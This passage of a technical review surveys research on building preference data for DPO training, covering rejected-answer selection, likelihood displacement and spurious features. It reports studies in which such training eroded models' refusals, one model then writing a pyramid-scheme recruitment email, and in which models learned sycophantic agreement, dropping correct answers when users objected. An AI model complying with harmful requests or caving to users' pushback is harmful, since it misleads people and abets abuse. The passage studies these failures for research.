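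The constant β may also contribute. Pan and colleagues set it to 0.1, while Xiao and colleagues used 0.01 for three of their four models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct. At the lower value, the policy has to shift its log-probabilities ten times as far before a pair loses weight, so an uninformative pair can do more damage. Neither study varied the source of the answers or β while holding everything else fixed, so these explanations remain untested.

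### On-policy rejected answers

An on-policy answer is one that the model in training wrote. Marking such an answer as rejected makes the model less likely to repeat something it does, whereas a rejected answer from another model may contain a mistake that the model in training would never make.

Pan and colleagues replaced part of their UltraFeedback data with pairs containing on-policy answers. When the chosen answers were high quality, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with 10% on-policy pairs and to 39.2% with 20%. This gain of almost five points is larger than the effect of moving the rejected answer from second-best to worst. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also rose from 80.8% to 82.2%, but the score on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, fell from 58.6% to 56.7%.

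The gain may not come from the rejected answers alone. The text describes the on-policy answers as rejected, but the published algorithm can make them either chosen or rejected. It samples eight answers from the model and compares the best one with the original chosen answer. The higher-scoring of the two becomes the chosen answer, and the other becomes the rejected one. The change can therefore improve the chosen answers too, and it always produces a hard comparison, because the best of eight is a strong answer.

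With low-quality chosen answers, the reported gain in win rate was smaller, from 25.8% to 27.7%. Even this may be an overstatement, because the 25.8% baseline comes from the dataset that paired low-quality chosen answers with the worst answers. The chosen answers' average score instead matches the dataset that paired medium-quality chosen answers with the worst, which had a win rate of 26.7%.

Questions with a known answer allow a more direct way to find hard on-policy mistakes. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) builds a DPO dataset by sampling 16 answers to each question and marking the most frequent wrong one as rejected. This picks the error the model is most prone to make, while the lowest-scoring of 200 answers may be a mistake it would rarely repeat.

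More elaborate selection does not always give better results. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested rules for picking pairs from a model's own answers during training. With the prompts and the labelling and training budgets fixed, random selection was hard to improve on.

### Weak answers that improve a stronger model

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a useful difference between two answers can be enough to train a model, even if that model already writes better ones. If the quality of the chosen answer mattered most, answers from a weak model should instead make poor training data for a stronger one.

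In one experiment, researchers removed from UltraFeedback every answer written by a model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the remaining chosen answers lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO on the same answers, paired with worse ones, raised it to 59.0. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuning lowered the average from 63.9 to 56.1, and DPO raised it to 64.5.

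A toy experiment compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO by counting bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally wrote 5.9 headings per answer. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with almost every word becoming a heading, because the model learned to write more headings and the pairs set no limit. Preferring two headings to three reduced the count to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on both sides left the original count almost unchanged.

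The main experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the same starting model as Pan and colleagues. A small model wrote every chosen answer, and a smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected answer, with no judge to check which was better. The experiment compared these pairs with Tülu 3's official preference data. To build that data, Tülu 3's developers had gathered answers from much larger models and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them.

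| Training data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Trained model's average | Trained model on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | not applicable | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| Official Tülu 3 data | several models | 63.0 | 32.8 |

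The averages cover 11 benchmarks. The pairs from the 3-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models did as well as the official data, although GPT-4o rated their chosen answers lower on average (3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44). The recipe also raised the average of a second model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0. With that model's own preference data, the average was 54.8.

Model size was a fairly good substitute for a judge. GPT-4o rated the larger model's answer as better on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead of labels based on model size gave an average of 62.9.

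Geng and colleagues also trained on answers from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Results improved as the average quality gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings made the trained model worse than before training. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model, and the rejected answers came from either the 32-billion or the 14-billion one. The researchers suspect that rejecting answers much better than the trained model's own teaches it to avoid good behaviour.

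Geng and colleagues give a mathematical account for a simple classifier with two weak teachers. When the teachers agree, the chosen and rejected labels are the same and cancel out, so the student learns only from their disagreements, in which the better teacher is right more often. If the teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time and make independent mistakes, the better one is right in 61% of their disagreements. Training on these disagreements improves the student unless the teachers' errors reinforce its own, which is rare when the classifier has many input features. For a student that is 80% accurate, they calculate that at least 90% of such teacher pairs would help once there are more than 2,000 features. Language models are much more complicated, and the theory does not predict the levelling-off they observed.

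### Chosen quality as a ceiling

Pan and colleagues say the quality of the chosen answers effectively sets a ceiling on the trained model. If this means the model can't outperform the chosen answers, the delta learning results contradict it. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scores 17.8 on AlpacaEval 2, yet training on its answers raised the Tülu model's score from 12.2 to 36.1.

Pan and colleagues' own ratio formula implies that DPO can improve a model even when the chosen answers come from a weaker one. Suppose a model solves 75% of problems, and the chosen and rejected answers come from models that solve 60% and 40%. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers would pull the model's accuracy down towards 60%. With β at 1, the chosen-to-rejected ratio is 1.5 for right answers and 0.67 for wrong ones, so DPO would raise the odds of a right answer from 3:1 to 6.75:1, which is an accuracy of 87%.

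The quality of the chosen answers also mattered in Geng and colleagues' experiments. Chosen answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is much weaker than the Tülu model, brought a smaller gain than their quality gap would predict. Once the chosen answers were about as good as the trained model's own, better ones made little further difference. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, helped only when the answers came from a stronger model, and its gains kept growing as that model got stronger.

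Pan and colleagues may have worked mostly below this threshold. UltraFeedback includes answers from many older models, so their low and medium answers could well be worse than what the Tülu model writes, but Pan and colleagues did not score the model's own answers for comparison. The choice of benchmark also matters. Moving from low to best chosen answers on UltraFeedback raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 10.7 points, but it raised accuracy by only 1.1 points on GSM8K and 3.4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Geng and colleagues found their plateau in an average over 11 benchmarks, most of which test knowledge, reasoning or programming.

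### Pairs that are too difficult

The right choice of rejected answer may also depend on what the model can learn to distinguish. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the difficulty of each pair by splitting the dataset in half at random, training a model on each half with DPO and calculating its loss on the other half. They did this for three random splits and averaged each pair's three losses. A high loss means that a model trained on similar data still ranks the pair wrongly or barely separates its two answers. The measure was stable, in that models learned to rank held-out pairs in much the same order across 40 runs with four models.

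The researchers then trained only on the easier half of a standard set of UltraFeedback pairs, working from easy to difficult.

| Starting model and data | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, all pairs | 15.1 | 12.5 |
| Mistral-7B, easier half | 27.1 | 28.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, all pairs | 18.2 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, easier half | 24.9 | 25.3 |

They took the figures for all pairs from the SimPO paper, so differences in training may account for some of the gap. Their own controlled comparison, which used one training recipe for each model and a reward model as judge, found a gap in the same direction. Training on the easier pairs worked about as well in random order as in order of difficulty.

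Reversing the labels on the most difficult 40% of pairs did not prevent the decline, which suggests that wrong labels were not the cause. Gao and colleagues conclude that these pairs exceed the model's capacity. In support, they found that training on 64% of a smaller dataset worked best for a model with 3 billion parameters, while 81% worked best for one with 14 billion.

The label test does not rule out pairs with no clear winner, since reversing a random label yields another random label. Some of the difficult pairs could be near-ties of the kind that did badly in Xiao and colleagues' experiment. Researchers also disagree about whether builders should discard near-ties. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues that they are useful with the right training.

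Dropping the difficult half had drawbacks. The models wrote longer answers, and Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 40.7% before preference training to 14.5%, compared with 30.4% after ordinary DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute this partly to the loss of mathematical examples, which tend to count as difficult, and partly to answers that were correct but in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised accuracy to 28.6%.

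### Confident errors in mathematics

In *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, a study of mathematical reasoning, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about difficult pairs. They used 4,134 pairs in which the chosen solution was correct and the rejected one ended in a wrong answer, and looked for the pairs that would be most useful at each stage of training.

Their measure of usefulness is approximately (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability that the current policy assigns to the correct order of a pair. It equals 9 when p is 0.1, 1 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9. The measure favours pairs that the policy confidently gets wrong. It gives less weight to pairs near p = 0.5, where the loss curves most sharply and updates tend to be less stable. The actual selection applies the same ratio to each answer separately and adjusts for length.

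A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 56.6 over eight mathematics benchmarks after training on all the pairs, 59.0 after training on the selected pairs, and 54.0 after training on a random selection of the same size. The size of the effect is uncertain because almost three-quarters of the gain over the full data came from two competition tests with 70 problems in total. The evidence is firmer for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where five runs of each method gave averages of 37.3 and 36.1.

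Gao and colleagues' difficult pairs did harm while Wu and colleagues' confident errors helped, even though both include comparisons that a model gets wrong. One plausible reason is the reliability of the labels. When the rejected solution has a wrong final answer, a policy that prefers it is making a real mistake. In a chat dataset, a policy's disagreement with the label may reflect a matter of taste or an error by the judge. The studies also used different losses and measured difficulty at different times. Gao and colleagues ranked the pairs once, before the main training run. Wu and colleagues found that the ranking by usefulness changed a great deal during training, with a correlation below 0.5 between early and late checkpoints.

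### Model size and the choice of scorer

Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the best way to select answers changes with model size, even between 3 and 14 billion parameters. A rule such as "reject the answer two standard deviations below the mean" may therefore not work for the far larger models that leading developers train.

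Which answers count as "best" and "worst" also depends on the scorer. Pan and colleagues report that their reward model and a language-model judge disagreed about which answer was better on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They kept the reward model because training on its rankings gave better results. Scoring errors matter more when the builder samples many answers, because the lowest of 200 scores is more likely than the lowest of five to result partly from a reward model error.

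A single score also doesn't distinguish between kinds of rejected answers. Garbled text, a false statement and a polite refusal can all receive the same low score, but rejecting each one teaches the model to avoid something different.

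## Measurements during training: when both answers lose probability

The experiments so far judged models after training. Researchers who track the two answers' probabilities during DPO training often find that both fall, even the chosen answer's.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2 Medium, a small OpenAI model, trained on 100 pairs. The table lists the average log-probability of a whole answer.

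| Passes over the data | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

Training widened the gap, as the DPO loss is designed to do, but the chosen answers' log-probability fell by 61, making a typical one more than 10²⁶ times less likely. Developers use far fewer than a thousand passes, but chosen answers also lose probability in ordinary training runs.

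During training, the average log-probability of the chosen answers can fall along with the loss. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The lost probability has to go to other answers. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if those answers are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

### A one-token example

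The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, each measured relative to the reference model, so the loss can improve even while the chosen answer becomes less likely. The chosen answer loses probability because the model uses the same weights for both answers, and an update that makes the rejected answer less likely can also lower the probability of the chosen one.

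A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the *hidden embedding*. It also stores a list of numbers for each token, called the token's *unembedding*. To score a token as the next one, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. It then exponentiates the scores of all the tokens and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives the probabilities.

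Suppose each list has only two numbers and the model knows three tokens: "No" is (2, 0), "Never" is (3, 2) and "Yes" is (−2, 0). The first number roughly measures how negative the word is. To prefer "No" over "Never", training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (−1, −2). Each unit of movement changes the score of "No" by −2, "Never" by −7 and "Yes" by +2. A quarter of a unit has this effect:

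| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No | 80% | 65% |
| Never | 5% | 1% |
| Yes | 15% | 33% |

"No" is now 56 times as likely as "Never", up from 16 times, which lowers the DPO loss from 0.693 to 0.633 with β at 0.1. But "No" has become less likely, and "Yes" has become more than twice as likely. This happens because "Never" is more negative than "No", so subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives a direction that points towards "Yes".

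In this example, training changes only the hidden embedding. If it changed only the unembeddings instead, "No" would gain probability. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token never loses probability in that case. Real training changes both, and the result depends on which effect is stronger.

They tested this on real models by asking each model whether it would make a given statement, with a one-token answer. After brief supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt for 100 steps. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" dropped from 0.98 to 0.39, and in some runs "Maybe", "No" or "Never" became more likely.

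However, the reversals of meaning were brief. After five steps "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average in OLMo-1B, but by step 25 variants of "No", such as a lower-case "no" after a space, had gained the most. Without the initial fine-tuning, the chosen tokens still lost probability in all three models tested, but only Gemma-2B shifted towards the opposite answer.

### Predicting the fall with CHES

In a longer answer, every token position has its own hidden embedding. Razin and colleagues add these up over the chosen answer to get s⁺ and over the rejected answer to get s⁻. Their *centered hidden embedding similarity*, or CHES, is

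$$\text{CHES} = s^+ \cdot s^- - \lVert s^+ \rVert^2$$

The dot is the same multiply-and-add operation as before, and the last term is s⁺ multiplied by itself in this way. The score is 0 if the two sums are identical, negative if they are at right angles, and positive if s⁻ points the same way as s⁺ but is twice as long. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. The formula comes from an expression for how fast that probability changes at a given moment, with a group of mostly positive coefficients set to 1.

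To test the prediction, Razin and colleagues ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by CHES score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained models separately on each group. Groups with higher scores showed more displacement, without exception. Chosen answers gained probability in the low-scoring groups and lost a great deal in the high-scoring ones. Counting the edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement, and neither did comparing only the final hidden embeddings.

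CHES also depends on answer length. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the products between hidden embeddings were positive, so a long rejected answer tends to raise the score. Razin and colleagues therefore filtered data using a version that divides each sum by the number of tokens. Neither version predicts which answers will gain the lost probability, so a high score doesn't indicate whether displacement will be benign or catastrophic.

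### Training on two refusals

In their main experiment, from October 2024, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. They took 435 unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and used 85% of them, about 370, for training. The models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each wrote two answers to every prompt. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and a refusal always beat a non-refusal. If both answers got the same label, a reward model picked the winner.

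The models already refused most of these prompts, so both answers in the pair were refusals for over 70% of them. One pass of DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Rates fell by similar amounts on the test prompts.

In one case, the prompt asked for an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme. Both of Llama's original answers declined and offered other help, in slightly different words. After training on pairs like this, Llama wrote the email.

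A pair of refusals doesn't compare refusing with complying. It directly trains only the choice of wording, but lowering the probability of one refusal also lowers the probability of what the two have in common. Pairs of two non-refusals also lowered refusal rates when Razin and colleagues trained on them alone. Choosing the winner at random when both answers were of the same kind made little difference, so the reward model's preferences among refusals didn't cause the drop.

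The training settings probably made the effect larger. For each model, the researchers used the highest learning rate at which training remained stable, which was 50 times the rate in their one-token tests. They don't claim that such failures are universal, and they note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following. They expect almost any displacement to do harm in mathematics, where few answers are correct.

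### What filtering achieved

Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower length-adjusted CHES scores than pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores and trained again. They also tried adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, and training on human-labelled answers from other models, where the chosen answer was always a refusal and the rejected answer was always a non-refusal.

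| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with fine-tuning term, all pairs | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO, lowest-scoring 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose, by more than with the fine-tuning term |
| DPO, human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

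Filtering raised refusal rates, but the chosen refusals still became less likely, so the models must have shifted probability towards other refusals. This form of displacement is benign, so a fall in the chosen answer's probability does not reliably indicate a problem by itself.

Keeping 5% of the 370 pairs leaves about 18, less than one batch of 32. If the filtered run also made a single pass, it consisted of one update, compared with about 12 for the full data. The comparison did not include a run on a random 5% of the pairs, which would have shown how much of the benefit came from training less. Keeping up to 15% worked equally well, but refusal rates fell again beyond that.

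A builder could get much of the same result without CHES by pairing each refusal with a non-refusal, as in the human-labelled data. Training on such pairs has the opposite risk, that the model learns to refuse too broadly.

### How the rejected answer comes to dominate

Two studies trace the problem to the rejected answer's part of the loss. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, calculate how steeply the DPO loss changes with each answer's probability. The slope is steeper for the rejected answer by a factor equal to the chosen probability divided by the rejected one. If these are 0.4 and 0.1, it is four times as steep, and if the rejected probability drops to 0.001 while the chosen one stays at 0.4, it is 400 times as steep. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, add that driving the rejected probability to zero minimizes the loss at almost any probability of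 the chosen answer.

The steep slope matters less than these figures suggest. Training changes the scores inside the network, and a given change in score moves a tiny probability by a correspondingly tiny amount, which cancels the steepness. DPO pushes the two answers' log-probabilities in opposite directions with equal force, but the chosen answer's can't rise above 0, while the rejected answer's can fall without limit. The chosen answer's log-probability can fall too only if the answers have something in common, and Yan and colleagues point to shared tokens and patterns.

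In Yan and colleagues' toy network, which had four prompts and ten possible responses, the chosen responses gained probability at first. As the probability of the rejected responses approached zero, the chosen responses began to lose probability, and responses outside the data gained it. When Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses fell.

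Yan and colleagues expected on-policy answers to weaken the effect, because a rejected answer's probability takes longer to reach zero when it starts high. They trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems, using answers from either the model itself or outside sources. The table shows the percentage of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks.

| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | 13B model | 33B model |
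|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | No preference training | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Own | Own | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Outside | Own | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Own | Outside | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Outside | Outside | 26.8 | 46.6 |

Training on the model's own pairs gave the best scores and the slowest fall in the rejected answers' probability. The pattern is weaker for the larger model, which did nearly as well on outside pairs. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the pairs' source, because the quality of the answers changed with it. On-policy pairs do not guarantee safety either, since the models in the refusal experiment wrote both answers themselves.

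### Pairs that stay in the wrong order

Even when the gap widens, the rejected answer may still be more likely than the chosen one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most of the released preference-trained models they tested scored below 60% on common datasets. Zephyr scored 42% on one of these datasets, AlpacaFarm, or 54% after an adjustment for length. Perfect training would have given 98% or more at typical values of β.

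They also trained their own models and looked at the training pairs. When held-out loss was lowest in a run with Pythia 2.8B, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had in the wrong order. Most of the improvement came from widening the gap on pairs that were already in the right order.

The more the reference model favors the rejected answer in a pair, the further the loss on that pair must fall before the chosen answer becomes more likely. If the rejected answer starts out e^c times as likely as the chosen one, the loss must fall to −log σ(βc). For long answers c can easily be 50, and with β at 0.1 the loss must then fall from 0.693 to 0.007.

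Low ranking accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a model gives poor answers. A short, bad answer can be more likely than a long, good one because it has fewer tokens. Chen and colleagues don't recommend using ranking accuracy to test quality. In their experiments, it rose with the win rate early in training but kept rising later while the win rate fell.

### Changing the loss to protect the chosen answer

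The simplest repair is to add a *likelihood term*, α times the negative log-probability of the chosen answer, as Razin and colleagues did. This term pushes the chosen answer up with constant strength α, whereas DPO's push starts at β/2 and then shrinks. With the common settings of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the added term is already 20 times as strong at the start. Cho and colleagues found that the likelihood term moved the policy far from the reference model in their long training run.

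A method called DPOP instead subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Cho and colleagues' own method, BDPO, limits the reward for suppressing the rejected answer. It replaces that answer's probability in the loss with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l|x) = \lambda\,\pi(y_l|x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)$$

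With λ at 0.5, the mixture can't fall below half the reference probability, so lowering the rejected answer's probability adds at most β log 2 to the margin. Any further gain has to come from raising the chosen answer's probability. If the loss on a single pair falls at every step, the chosen answer must keep at least half of its original probability.

The next table compares these methods on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, and on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

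| Loss | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| BDPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

BDPO scored highest in each column, 0.7 to 0.9 points above the runner-up. Each figure comes from one training run, and IFEval has only 541 prompts, so differences this small could be due to chance.

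Yan and colleagues tried weakening the push on the rejected answer by giving it a smaller β than the chosen answer. On a poem-writing task with the chosen answer's β at 0.1, lowering the rejected answer's β below about 0.08 brought no consistent improvement. They warn that weakening the push too far turns DPO into something close to supervised fine-tuning.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, changed the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Their loss, SquaredPO, divides β by the ratio of an answer's current probability to its reference probability. If an answer's probability falls to half its reference value, its β doubles, which works against a further fall.

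In one experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained to summarize Reddit posts. Under DPO, 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first pass through the training data continued to lose it in each of the next three passes. Under SquaredPO, the figure was 4.21%.

| Passes over the data | DPO, win rate | SquaredPO, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 51.0 |

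SquaredPO prevented the decline, but its model was barely better than the original at any point. After one pass, DPO was slightly ahead, so a developer who stops early would gain little from switching to SquaredPO. Pipano and colleagues did not tune SquaredPO's settings.

*ACPO* (2026) reports the same problem in models that handle both images and text. There, constraining one side of the pair kept the chosen answer's implicit score fairly steady. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue for DPO and related methods. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) adds that two policies can improve equally on the DPO objective while redistributing probability in very different ways.

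### Whether ranked lists would help

None of these studies measures displacement under a ranked-list loss. Razin and colleagues list a ranking method among those they did not test, and Cho and colleagues leave prompts with several pairs to future work.

In theory, every answer in a ranked list can also lose probability while the order improves, because the Plackett-Luce loss, like the pairwise loss, depends only on differences between scores. Pipano and colleagues show that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalizes drift only on the recorded answers. Under that objective, the best policy gives each recorded answer at most 37% of its reference probability if some answer outside the data would earn at least as high a reward. This holds for any number of recorded answers to a prompt.

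A list could still help by adding contrast. If a builder adds a harmful answer to two refusals and marks one refusal as best, the loss compares that refusal with a harmful answer as well as with another wording of a refusal. At the start of training, half of the downward push falls on the harmful answer and half on the other refusal. A list of three similar refusals would lack this contrast, and splitting it into all possible pairs would produce three pairs of the kind that lowered refusal rates.

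## Experiments on shortcuts in the data and on adding ties

In the refusal experiment, training damaged something that both answers in a pair shared, but the differences between answers can also cause problems. A label marks one whole answer as better without indicating why, so training favours every property that is more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. Some of these properties are *spurious features*, which correlate with being chosen in the data but don't improve an answer. Typical examples are length, formatting and the style of the model that wrote the answer.

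### A habit inherited from the models that wrote the data

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced one such case in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They studied OLMo 3, whose developers released the preference data and the intermediate versions of the model. When the model answered a factual multiple-choice question correctly, they objected with a message such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

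Almost half of the 260,000 preference pairs followed the recipe of Geng and colleagues, with Qwen3-32B writing the chosen answers and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B writing the rejected ones. Qwen3-32B gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, and one trained with the labels swapped gave in 0.6% of the time.

Almost none of the pairs resemble the test. Only 4% of the full dataset consists of conversations with several turns, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 examples. The chosen answers also agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones. When just one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen answer only 10.6% of the time.

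The ratio formula from the theory of DPO suggests how the habit could spread anyway. Here the ratio is how much more likely Qwen3-32B is to write an answer than Qwen3-0.6B is. A network that learns this ratio on the training prompts may carry it over to other conversations, including ones where the user objects. Blank and colleagues tested this with 15 combinations of source models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two source models' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. But larger models were often more sycophantic, so the correlation doesn't fully separate this habit from other effects of the size gap.

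Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers produced less than half the increase that DPO did, which suggests that the contrast between chosen and rejected answers is the main cause. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not help. The increase was less than half as large when the pairs came from a varied pool of models and GPT-4.1 judged them, probably because a single model's habits no longer distinguished the chosen answers from the rejected ones.

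### Safety data from one model and from several

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found a similar problem in safety training. They fine-tuned six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on general and safety data. They then built preference pairs in seven ways from the same 10,000 safety prompts and trained each model with DPO. They gave each model 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark, and GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, with a 5 counting as a successful attack. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks, so lower is safer.

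| Chosen over rejected | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen2.5-7B | Average of all six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own best over its own worst | 16 | 3 | 29 | 14.3 |
| Best over worst from 11 models | 30 | 5 | 39 | 22.2 |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 27 | 25 | 41 | 25.7 |
| Best over worst from six models of similar size | 26 | 17 | 40 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o's answer over the model's own | 56 | 52 | 66 | 53.8 |
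| Larger model's answer over the model's own | 50 | 62 | 68 | 54.8 |
| Original human-chosen answer over the model's own | 64 | 56 | 68 | 56.5 |

A model's own answers gave the lowest rate for all six models. Using GPT-4o's answers as the chosen ones gave a rate almost four times as high on average. General benchmarks did not reveal the problem. On Llama-3.1-8B, a comparable set of recipes applied to general prompts had averages between 56% and 58%.

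Wang and colleagues blame a shortcut, in which a policy can lower its loss by recognising GPT-4o's style without learning anything about safety. They trained a linear classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. On the GPT-4o pairs, it scored nearly all the chosen answers close to 1 and nearly all the rejected ones close to 0. The scores overlapped much more when both answers came from the model itself. The DPO loss on the GPT-4o pairs also fell almost to zero within the first few steps. Attack rates were lowest after training on pairs that the classifier could separate moderately well, and higher when the pairs were very easy or very hard to separate.

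The classifier doesn't identify the cue. The researchers tried to remove three possible cues from the pairs with human-chosen answers, where the attack rate had been 51%. The rate was 49% after matching the average lengths, 60% after cleaning up the formatting, and 53% after matching the answers' relevance to the prompt. With 100 test prompts, only the change from cleaning up the formatting is close to large enough to matter, and it was an increase rather than the expected decrease.

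Another difference between the recipes could explain much of the gap. In the first, second and fourth rows, a reward model picked the better and worse answers. In the bottom three rows, the model's own answer was always the rejected one, even if it was a good refusal. The models had already had safety training, so many of these rejected answers were probably refusals. Training against them could have made the models less likely to refuse in general, as it did for Razin and colleagues. The comparison between the first two rows is therefore the fairest test of mixing sources, and they differ by 8 points on average instead of 40.

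Even that difference depends on the measure. A cruder test counts an attack as successful unless the answer contains a stock refusal phrase. The average attack success rate on that test was 54% for models trained on their own answers and 36% for those trained on answers from the pool of 11 models. All the safety prompts were harmful, so a model that refused every request would have scored perfectly.

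### Why more data may not remove a shortcut

A builder might hope that a large, correctly labelled dataset would teach the model to ignore spurious features. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, prove that unlimited data is generally not enough. They divide the features of an answer into *causal* ones, which determine its quality, and spurious ones. Their theorem says that DPO generically gives spurious features a nonzero weight if these differ on average between chosen and rejected answers, or if they are correlated with the causal features. It rests on several assumptions:

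- The policy scores an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features, and training changes only the weights.
- Changing a spurious feature while holding the causal ones fixed would not change raters' preferences.
- No feature difference is an exact combination of the others.
- The margins stay small enough for a straight line to replace the logistic curve.

An example with two features shows the mechanism. Let q be the chosen answer's quality minus the rejected answer's, and let ℓ be the same difference in length. The margin is m = w_q q + w_ℓ ℓ, where the w's are the learned weights multiplied by β. For small margins, the strength of DPO's push on a pair is about 1/2 − m/4. Training settles when these pushes average to zero for each feature, which gives two equations:

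$$\overline{q^2}\,w_q + \overline{q\ell}\,w_\ell = 2\,\overline{q} \qquad\qquad \overline{q\ell}\,w_q + \overline{\ell^2}\,w_\ell = 2\,\overline{\ell}$$

The bars are averages over all pairs. Suppose every label is right, with a quality gap of 1 in half the pairs and 3 in the other half. At either gap, the chosen answer is one unit longer in 80% of pairs and one unit shorter in 20%. The averages are 2 for q, 0.6 for ℓ, 5 for q², 1 for ℓ² and 1.2 for qℓ. Solving the equations gives a weight of 0.72 on quality and 0.34 on length, so an extra unit of length counts almost half as much as an extra unit of quality. Collecting more pairs of the same kind leaves the averages, and therefore the weights, unchanged.

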